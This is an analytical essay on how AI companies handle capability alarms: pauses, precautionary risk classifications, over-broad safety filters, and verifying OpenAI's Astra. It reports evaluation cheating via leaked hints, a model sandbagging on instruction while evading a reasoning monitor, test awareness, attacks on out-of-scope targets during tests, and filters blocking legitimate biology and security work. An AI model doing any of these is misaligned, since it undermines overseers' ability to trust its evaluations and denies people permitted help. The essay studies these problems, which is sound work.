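Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training. Amodei wrote that no incident, and no credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Johnson described it as a delay to a model's release, but the passage from Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym quotes is about pretraining.

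The same essay describes other delays. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 people to safety work. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models.

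Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic may lose less than six weeks of progress. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computing power on later stages of their training. The announcement also didn't visibly hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although a single day's price may reflect many other things.

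Anthropic probably lost more of its lead through an earlier delay. It had its first Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger protections against hacking were ready. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was answering a critic, so he had a reason to stress what Anthropic had given up. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Holding back Mythos could keep such abilities from attackers only until someone else released a model that had them.

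None of these was a false alarm. The Hugging Face break-in happened. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, after the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Anthropic's pretraining delay was not a response to an alarm. A less certain case is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. Nobody has shown that this alarm was false.

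These cases can still help estimate F, because a two-week pause delays work by the same amount whether or not the alarm was real. A direct figure would have to come from a company that investigated an alarm, found it was false and added up the work it had lost.

The break-in also gives some idea of M. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Stopping it might not have prevented the break-in, but it would have delayed only one test. The break-in led to a two-week pause in training, months of security work and a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, even though it did far less damage than the thresholds are meant to prevent.

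### Blocked users and delayed defenders

Much of the burden of a response falls on people outside the company. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a filter diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false positives and, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. In August, it retrained the filter, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Most of the diverted requests were therefore ones Anthropic was willing to allow, such as questions about lab results or symptoms, once the filter could distinguish them from dangerous ones.

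Professional biology researchers and drug developers remained blocked. The harm is hard to measure because nobody records the experiments that a researcher would have planned with a better model.

Complaints are easier to count but may be a poor guide to how often filters flag harmless work. According to SC Media, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made more than 30 reports in April 2026 that the filters had flagged harmless work, including material for cybersecurity courses. That is very few for a widely used product, but most people who run into a refusal probably rephrase the request or switch to another model without reporting it.

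Blocking security work can also increase the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell the investigators from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines.

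In this case the harm was small. Using AI, the team did in hours what usually takes days, and because they ran the model themselves, the stolen login details stayed inside the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the experience is not an argument against safeguards. But a smaller company might not have the hardware or skill to run such a model during an attack, which would give an intruder more time.

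Developers can limit this harm by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI runs an invitation-only programme for security teams that need less restricted models. Advance vetting doesn't help a company that only discovers it needs access when it is already under attack.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore warnings after earlier ones have proved false. If it applies to AI, each false alarm will make staff, other companies and governments slower to act on the next true one. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, and it is mixed.

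Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence for the effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. After allowing for other influences on casualties, it found that a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas).

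Surveys suggest a weaker effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents' beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the true rate in their county, and the true rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. People may misreport their own behaviour, so the casualty figures deserve more weight. But if residents don't know their county's record, it is less clear how that record could be causing the deaths.

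Professionals who can check a warning for themselves may resist the effect. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues studied 495 collision alerts, nearly half of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that these controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and often deal with a conflict before the alert sounds.

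A company's safety staff are in a similar position if they can read the records of a test and run it again. Outsiders who hear only that a model "may" have reached a threshold are more like residents hearing a siren. Capability alarms are much rarer than tornado warnings or collision alerts, so people have less chance to get used to them. But a single well-publicised mistake might stand out more.

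The way a company words its alarms could matter as much as how often they are wrong. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads based on advice from a computer program. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. If a model later proved safe, a company that had announced a 32% chance that it was dangerous would have less to retract than one that had declared it dangerous.

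The decision rule can include this loss of trust as part of F. Suppose each false alarm makes people two percentage points less likely to heed the next true one. That adds 0.02 × M to F. If M is fifty times F, this doubles F and raises the line from 2% to about 4%. A 20-point drop would raise it to about 18%. The company would then do better to check its weaker alarms before responding to them publicly.

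Companies can also lose trust by hiding a response from users. Claude Fable 5 launched with restrictions on helping people develop frontier language models, and users could not see when these applied. Anthropic later apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It made the restrictions visible, which lets users report false positives, but warned that users might see more of these while it refined the filters.

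### If the safeguards would soon be needed anyway

Some people argue that a false alarm does little harm because models are improving so quickly. If the model that was flagged isn't dangerous, one of its successors soon will be, and the company has only built its safeguards a few months early.

This argument is a good one for work that stays useful. OpenAI's better isolation of its research systems from the internet will protect later models whether or not Astra needed it. The same is true of Anthropic's work on securing its weights. For such work, the only downside of a false alarm is having to do it sooner, perhaps in a hurry and with resources taken from other projects.

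The total computing power used for monitoring depends on how long after the alarm the dangerous model arrives. If it arrives three months later, monitoring at a 20% overhead will have used as much computing power as about two and a half weeks of the inference it covers. If it takes two years, monitoring will have used about 21 weeks' worth. A company that never checks whether the alarm was real could keep using this computing power without noticing.

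Other losses are permanent. A company that lifts a pause can't recover the weeks in which a rival caught up, and a patient who might have got better advice in June isn't helped by a filter that improves in August. The argument also depends on safeguards built for one model suiting the next, but Anthropic had to rewrite the rules for Fable 5's biology filter and retrain it within months of launch.

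The harm from a false alarm therefore depends largely on how broad the response is and how easily the company can reverse it. Blocking nearly all biology questions was crude, but people in every other field could use Fable 5 at once, and Anthropic could loosen the filter as it improved. Anthropic estimated that the alternative was to withhold the whole model from general use for weeks or months. If the biology alarm had been false, the filter would have inconvenienced people with biology questions, while withholding the model would have delayed every user. The less disruptive response has a lower F, so a company can justify it on weaker evidence and keep a full pause for alarms that are more likely to be true or dangers that a narrower measure could not contain.

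## Acting on a danger that cannot be ruled out

Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each added safeguards to a model without having shown that it was dangerous. This is precautionary classification, in which a company treats a model as above a capability threshold because its testers can't show that it is below.

Anthropic (2024) committed in its policy to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if staff could not make the required case that the model was far enough below it.

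The argument for this standard has three premises:

1. Testing can't show that a strong model lacks the dangerous ability.
2. Missing a real danger would be far worse than responding to a false one.
3. The safeguards are bearable even if they turn out to be unnecessary.

### What the tests could exclude

Tests can sometimes rule out a danger, so the first premise is too strong. If they never could, every model would need the extra safeguards, yet companies cleared several models during this period. They could because a dangerous task usually depends on simpler skills. A model that gets basic virology wrong is unlikely to guide anyone through making a virus.

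In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic calls a test a "rule-out" evaluation if failing it shows that a model is below the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model is above it, because making a weapon requires more than correct answers. That conclusion requires a "rule-in" evaluation, which has a higher bar and typically compares people who have the model with people who don't. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests because these comparisons are slow and complex.

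In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who had Opus 4 scored 63%. The Opus 4 average was 2.53 times the internet-only average. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The Opus 4 result was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that threshold to rule the danger out.

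That was reasonable given such small groups. Anthropic reported the internet group's average as 25% ± 13%, and Opus 4 would have crossed the threshold if that average had been 22%. On the other hand, every participant made critical failures.

Another test used two long virology tasks. A score below 50% would rule out the danger, a score above 80% would count as evidence for it, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle range, but Anthropic cleared it because other evidence, including experts' attempts to misuse it, was less worrying. "Cannot rule out" was therefore a judgement about all the evidence, and Anthropic reached different conclusions about the two models although neither had scored below 50% on either task.

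Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of filters and security controls stricter than its usual ones. The tests were only part of the reason. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching an earlier model, the company had decided to use ASL-3 for its next most advanced one even if it hadn't established the need. It wanted to be ready, and it expected the first version of the safeguards to need work.

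OpenAI's first precautionary classification in biology followed in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported mixed evidence. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the model did no better than its predecessors. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it 15 virology questions that the earlier model o3 usually got wrong, and it failed those too. But on ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5.

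OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models had already been close to the High level, and that several recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together take a model past it. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the last one, since a company could approve every small step and never notice that it had passed the threshold. But it doesn't establish at which step a company should act, so the choice of ChatGPT agent was partly arbitrary.

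OpenAI had a more definite rule for hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, for finding and exploiting flaws, carrying out a whole attack, and doing so consistently. Passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level, so OpenAI could rule out that level for a model that failed any of them. It had done so for GPT-5.2-Codex, which was not consistent enough.

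GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional capture-the-flag exercises and did slightly better at exploiting web applications (90% against 87%). It did much better in simulated attacks on networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight. The standard was generous, since one success in 16 attempts counted as completing a scenario. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the High level. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the result on social media, he left out that qualification and called the model the first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

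Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports two alerts for the same model. One concerned help with cyberattacks. Deep Think reached the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first to reach, but Google found that Deep Think had not reached the capability level itself. In one set of hacking exercises, it solved 86 of the 89 easy and medium ones but only 3 of the 13 hard ones. Google added safeguards and tested more often. The other alert concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google wrote that it needed more evaluation to decide whether the model had reached the capability level, and it put extra safeguards in place in the meantime.

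The first premise still holds in a weaker form. Quick tests can rule out a dangerous capability when a model is well short of the threshold, but not as models get close to it, and the tests that might settle the question take much longer.

### When the safeguards are bearable

The second premise is easiest to accept for biological weapons, because an engineered virus could spread far beyond the first victims. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that releasing ChatGPT agent without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though he couldn't say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm (Fortune, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, praised the classification in *Risky Business* as a practice for other developers to copy.

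When a company says it cannot rule out a danger, the chance of that danger could be 1% or 60%. The statement may be enough to justify a safeguard that does little harm, but to justify a more harmful response, such as a long pause, the company needs at least a rough estimate of the probability.

The third premise held up fairly well for the safeguards of 2025. Anthropic's filters blocked a narrow range of biological information, allowed exemptions for vetted users, and added what the company called moderate computing overhead. Google's security already met the standard it recommends for the threshold in question, so the weapons alert required no new security work. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, but it was much less confident about higher levels. The argument therefore supports filters better than it supports a halt to training, although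 the same uncertain test may lead to either.

### Disputes over whether companies followed their rules

A precautionary classification protects people only if the company applies the safeguards that come with it. OpenAI's framework calls for protections against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work once the model is rated High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex, saying the company did not appear to have put these protections in place before release (Fortune, 2026).

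OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune reports that OpenAI considers the extra protections necessary only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI may always have meant this, but it explained the condition in the safety report it released with the model, just when the stricter reading would have applied. The same report said the model's results suggested improved long-horizon autonomy. This doesn't prove that the model had reached the level OpenAI had in mind, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI didn't state that level.

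In July 2025, *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's safety claims, had already criticized the trigger for these protections as unclear and said that OpenAI didn't seem to measure autonomy. It also noted that OpenAI had not said whether the security controls for a High model were in place. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the Midas Project had made a further complaint about the Astra releases, over missing risk assessments.

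*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article published around the launch of Opus 4, accused the company of retreating from an earlier promise. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken that promise, since it had only treated the model as if it had reached ASL-3. If a company's duties apply only to models that have definitely crossed a threshold, it could get credit for caution by applying a precautionary label while avoiding some of those duties. Anthropic's 2024 rule prevented this for safeguards by requiring the same ones whether a model had definitely crossed the threshold or was only being treated as if it had. Other promises tied to a threshold should also apply in both cases.

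### Were the biology alarms of 2025 spurious?

The tests behind the biology alarms measured written answers and plans, but the thresholds concern what people could do with a model's help. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, responded to the Opus 4 decision by asking whether such tests measure the risk of amateurs developing bioweapons at all. The best evidence on this question comes from laboratory work.

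Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory study the company ran in 2024, with eight participants and fairly basic tasks. People with Claude did no better than people with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, included the Claude Opus 4 series, and ran without safety filters. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions,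 with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The trial centered on three tasks that model part of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any individual task was statistically significant.

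The null result is weaker than it sounds because the tasks were so hard that few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval allows for AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The 2024 study had also been poorly suited to showing an effect, because its tasks were too easy.

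Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

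The top of that range is just below the factor of 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic's figure was for the whole route to a weapon, while the trial's estimate is for a single laboratory task. Hong and colleagues also supplied the equipment and materials, tested the steps separately and simplified some of them, so the trial can't show whether a model would help someone find a supplier, set up a laboratory or connect the steps.

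The participants resembled the people Anthropic's threshold describes, since most were undergraduates and most studied science or engineering. They may still have been worse than a determined attacker at getting help from a model. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. However, people who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so more practice might not have changed much. In the assembly task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, mistakes that a stronger model might not make. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

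The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virus builders. It does not show whether they gave the "significant" help that the thresholds describe, partly because nobody has said how much help counts as significant. It also provides little evidence about ChatGPT agent, which was not among the models listed for the trial.

Even if these models were below the threshold, the companies had no easy test that would have shown it. An eight-week laboratory study with 153 participants did not settle the question, and its results appeared nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4.

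### When every strong model trips the alarm

The most serious objection to precautionary classification is that it no longer distinguishes between strong models once almost all of them receive it. Some of the tests had nearly reached that point by 2025. On OpenAI's virology questions, even GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had not classified as High, beat the average human score. OpenAI also counts a refusal to answer as a success when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. This prevents a model from looking incapable because it refuses, but it also makes the threshold easier to cross.

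Suppose 5% of models are dangerous and a test flags all of them, but also flags 90% of the safe ones. An alarm then raises the probability of danger only from 5% to about 5.5%. The company would learn almost nothing from the alarm, and neither would a government it was trying to persuade.

Classifications of this kind also tend to last. A month after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same biology classification in almost the same words, and it was still applying that classification to the GPT-5 family in February 2026. When Anthropic announced the safeguards for Opus 4, it said that it might remove them if further study put the model below the threshold. No company appears to have reversed one of these decisions. To do so, a company would have to rule out a danger that it could not rule out before, and few people have a reason to pay for that study when a stronger model will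 soon replace the one in question.

One reply is that the standard did distinguish between models when it mattered. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 on the day it classified Opus 4. OpenAI cleared GPT-5.2-Codex of the hacking risk before classifying its successor, and it ruled out the High level for AI self-improvement in GPT-5.3-Codex. The first alarm in each area was informative, and later ones mostly confirmed that newer models had not become weaker. This defends the early decisions well, but it also implies that repeating the label adds little.

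Another reply is that safeguards don't need to show whether a model is dangerous. If biology filters are cheap and stronger models are coming, a company can reasonably make the filters standard instead of asking whether each model needs them. This works as long as the filters stay cheap, but it gives the people they wrongly block no date when anyone will reconsider the filters.

In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic accepted much of the objection. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated, which was part of the reason it dropped its promise to pause. But it still considered the policy a success inside the company, where the thresholds had motivated staff to build better filters.

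Companies could preserve more information by publishing "has reached the level" and "cannot be ruled out" as separate findings, as Google did with Deep Think. When they classify a model, they could also state which result would lead them to lift the classification. Neither step would make the tests better at ruling out a danger. That ability matters more at OpenAI's Critical level, which the company could not rule out for Astra in August 2026, because the response can include stopping development, and a company can't keep development stopped permanently as a precaution.

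## How to verify an alarm

A company that stops work because it cannot rule out a danger then has to find out whether the danger is real. The most complete public example is OpenAI's investigation of Astra, which took 25 days from the first announcement to the confirmation.

### How OpenAI investigated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Before settling the question, the company paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened protection of its weights, and set up monitoring for every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It also informed the US government voluntarily, a White House official told Axios.

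Astra's most impressive score, on ExploitBench, was also one of the most doubtful. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and the published fix, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The scoring is generous, with full marks if any of five attempts succeeds and partial credit for partial progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting tested. But the flaws were already public, so contamination was possible.

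OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. noze's commentary on the launch, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, treats the fall from 100% as a sign of how much of the perfect score was due to the test rather than the model. But the two scores are hard to compare. OpenAI describes the new results in terms of how often Astra got its own code to run, which seems stricter than ExploitBench's scoring, which takes the best of five attempts and gives partial credit. The newer flaws may also be harder. With only 20 flaws, the new score is also imprecise, since solving 8 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%.

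During the retest, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This was more informative than the score because Astra could not have memorised a published attack on either flaw.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both well defended. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

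If OpenAI had stopped at the first success, its best evidence would have contained an artefact. An expert test of a real target can also have a faulty setup, so it needs checking as carefully as a benchmark does.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that at first only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features.

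### Eight checks and what each can miss

The Astra case suggests a general procedure of securing the model first, because the alarm may be real, and then running checks in order of the effort they take, starting with the easiest.

| Step | What it can expose | What it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the model and the records | Lost or altered evidence, or a change of model version | A fault in the test |
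| Read the transcripts | Copied answers, leaked hints and cheating | A remembered solution that the model carries out step by step |
| Regrade blind | Wrong answer keys, and grading that is too strict or too lax | A correct answer that the model got in the wrong way |
| Rerun the test | A lucky or unlucky run | A flaw that affects every run |
| Use fresh items | Contamination | A grader or tool that fails on the new items too |
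| Vary the tools | Answers that came from the setup | Whether the skill works on real targets |
| Have experts set up and supervise an attempt at the real task | A gap between the test and the real threat | How often the model would succeed, because experts can try only a few targets |
| Ask an independent group to repeat the work | The company's own mistakes and blind spots | Anything hidden by limits on the group's time or access |

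Securing the model includes saving the exact version that raised the alarm. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated company networks. In three of ten attempts, the newer version completed a network that no model had completed before. If a company retests with a later version and gets a different result, it can't tell whether the cause is a better test or a changed model.

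Staff can read transcripts within hours, and should do so even if nothing looks suspicious, because AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Transcripts also reveal smaller leaks. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to decide which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. Some earlier versions of Astra worked this out from a variable in the test environment whose name included "single_true". Astra itself scored zero, but OpenAI retired the test partly because of the leak.

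This step is becoming less reliable. OpenAI says Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers may see even less. AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated attacks.

In a blind regrade, reviewers don't know the original marks, which model they are grading or how close it is to the threshold. They also need a rule for scoring refusals. On a set of 60 biology questions, Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's alert line of 80%. Counting refusals as correct, as OpenAI does, raised the score to 90.00%. Whether this test raised an alarm depended entirely on how refusals were scored, so a company should choose the refusal rule before anyone sees the results.

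Regrading sometimes requires a better grader. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in browser software, but OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered. OpenAI added an AI agent that reads the record of the run and checks whether repairing the intended part of the code stops the attack. If the attack still works after the repair, the model probably used another flaw.

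A rerun is more useful if different staff set it up from the written instructions. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. Rerunning the same configuration would have repeated the error, and a similar score might have made the wrong result look confirmed.

Test items can be fresh without being recent. SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, uses 19 programs that the benchmark's developers wrote privately. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first try. Many of the 262 tasks use versions of the same program, so they provide far fewer than 262 independent results.

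Changing the tools for a retest can separate a model's real ability from help that the setup provided, and can also make the retest safer. OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version of ExploitGym that stays offline and doesn't let the model install software. Astra still succeeded on 42.4% of the tasks, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An outside group contributes most when it brings its own tasks, because if it only reruns the company's test, it will probably repeat any mistake in the answer key. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, used both public and private benchmarks when it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. CAISI also switched off the safeguards of the American models it used for comparison.

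### How much a second test adds

In the earlier example, an alarm from a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones raised the probability of danger from 5% to 32%. To see what another alarm adds, it helps to work with odds and a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe:

likelihood ratio = 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

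A probability of 5% equals odds of 1 to 19. The first alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the odds to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. A second alarm with the same ratio raises them to 81 to 19, a probability of 81%.

The second alarm counts this much only if the two tests make independent errors, meaning that a safe model that trips the first test is no more likely than any other safe model to trip the second. If the same flaw causes all the false alarms in both tests, any safe model that trips the first will also trip the second. The second alarm then adds almost no evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

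Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose half of the first test's false alarms come from a flaw that the second test shares. The second test will then flag all of that half and a tenth of the other half, which is 55% of the safe models that tripped the first test. The ratio for the second alarm is therefore 0.90 / 0.55, or about 1.6.

| How the second test relates to the first | Likelihood ratio of a second alarm | Probability of danger after both alarms |
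|---|---|---|
| Its errors are independent | 9 | 81% |
| It shares the flaw behind half of the false alarms | 1.6 | 44% |
| It shares the flaw behind all of them | About 1 | About 32% |

To check whether an alarm is real, a company should choose a second test that differs from the first. A mediocre test with new tasks and a new grader can provide more evidence than rerunning an excellent one.

The same calculation works for clean results. If the second test has independent errors and doesn't flag the model, the odds fall by a factor of nine, and the probability drops from 32% back to 5%, where it started. That is still above the 2% line at which the company in the earlier example should respond, so one clean retest is a poor reason to stand down. Another independent clean result would bring the probability down to about 0.6%.

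By this standard, OpenAI's two versions of ExploitBench don't count as two full tests. The new version removed the contamination, but both used flaws in V8 and required the same kind of attack. The expert tests were much more independent because they used neither known flaws nor an answer key. A model without the skill would almost never break into the official release of a well-defended browser. If its chance were one in a thousand, and a capable model succeeded 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a break-in would be 900. A single break-in would then raise the probability that the model has the skill from 5% to about 98%.

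### Whether Critical was the right level

That 98% would be the probability that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. One of the two routes to OpenAI's Critical level requires the model to do this in many well-protected critical systems, but the expert tests involved only one browser and one operating system.

The security company Irregular tested Astra separately. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser and a mobile device. These results confirm much of what OpenAI found, with different tasks and testers.

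But Irregular saw no successful attacks on systems with all their usual defences in place. In the browser test, for example, Irregular had switched off a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to get past. Astra solved none of the seven challenges that Irregular rated hardest.

I think OpenAI's positive result should count for more than Irregular's negative one, because a successful attack is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failed one. Irregular also reported testing without public internet access, whereas OpenAI gave Astra the web and dozens of helper agents. Seven challenges is also a small sample, and a model that solves none of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 35%. Irregular's difficulty ratings are predictions and may be rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones.

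The alarm was clearly real, since Astra has a dangerous ability that its predecessor had to a much smaller degree. But Irregular's results don't establish what "many" means in OpenAI's definition, so someone could accept every result and still argue that the model belonged near the top of High. OpenAI has not said how many systems count as many, so more testing might not settle that disagreement.

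### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in them were not substantial evidence about the model either way. OpenAI similarly suggests treating results from models that reason about how testers will grade them much like results from a contaminated test.

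When a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect varies more for capability alarms than for tests of behaviour. Recognising a test can't give a model the skill to break into a browser, so a genuine success still counts. A model that suspects a test might look for leaked answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp, but reviewers can often spot this in the transcripts.

A low score is harder to trust, because the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on WMDP, a public test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had underperformed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

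Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do so by itself. It does show that a model could deliberately produce a clean result that leads a company to stand down. If the alert line had been 75%, the instruction would have moved Astra's score from above the line to below it. Running more tests would not help much if the model could recognise all of them, because the tests' errors would no longer be independent.

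Tests of behaviour can mislead in both directions. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. AISI could not yet tell whether the model attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation. If so, the results would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real people.

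Testers can check whether test awareness affects a result by excluding runs in which a model mentions being tested. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and found 53% fewer serious violations by Astra. The reduction was about 57% when runs in which either model showed awareness of a test were excluded, so awareness did not seem to explain the improvement. This check depends on models writing down their suspicions, which Astra may do less often as its reasoning gets shorter.

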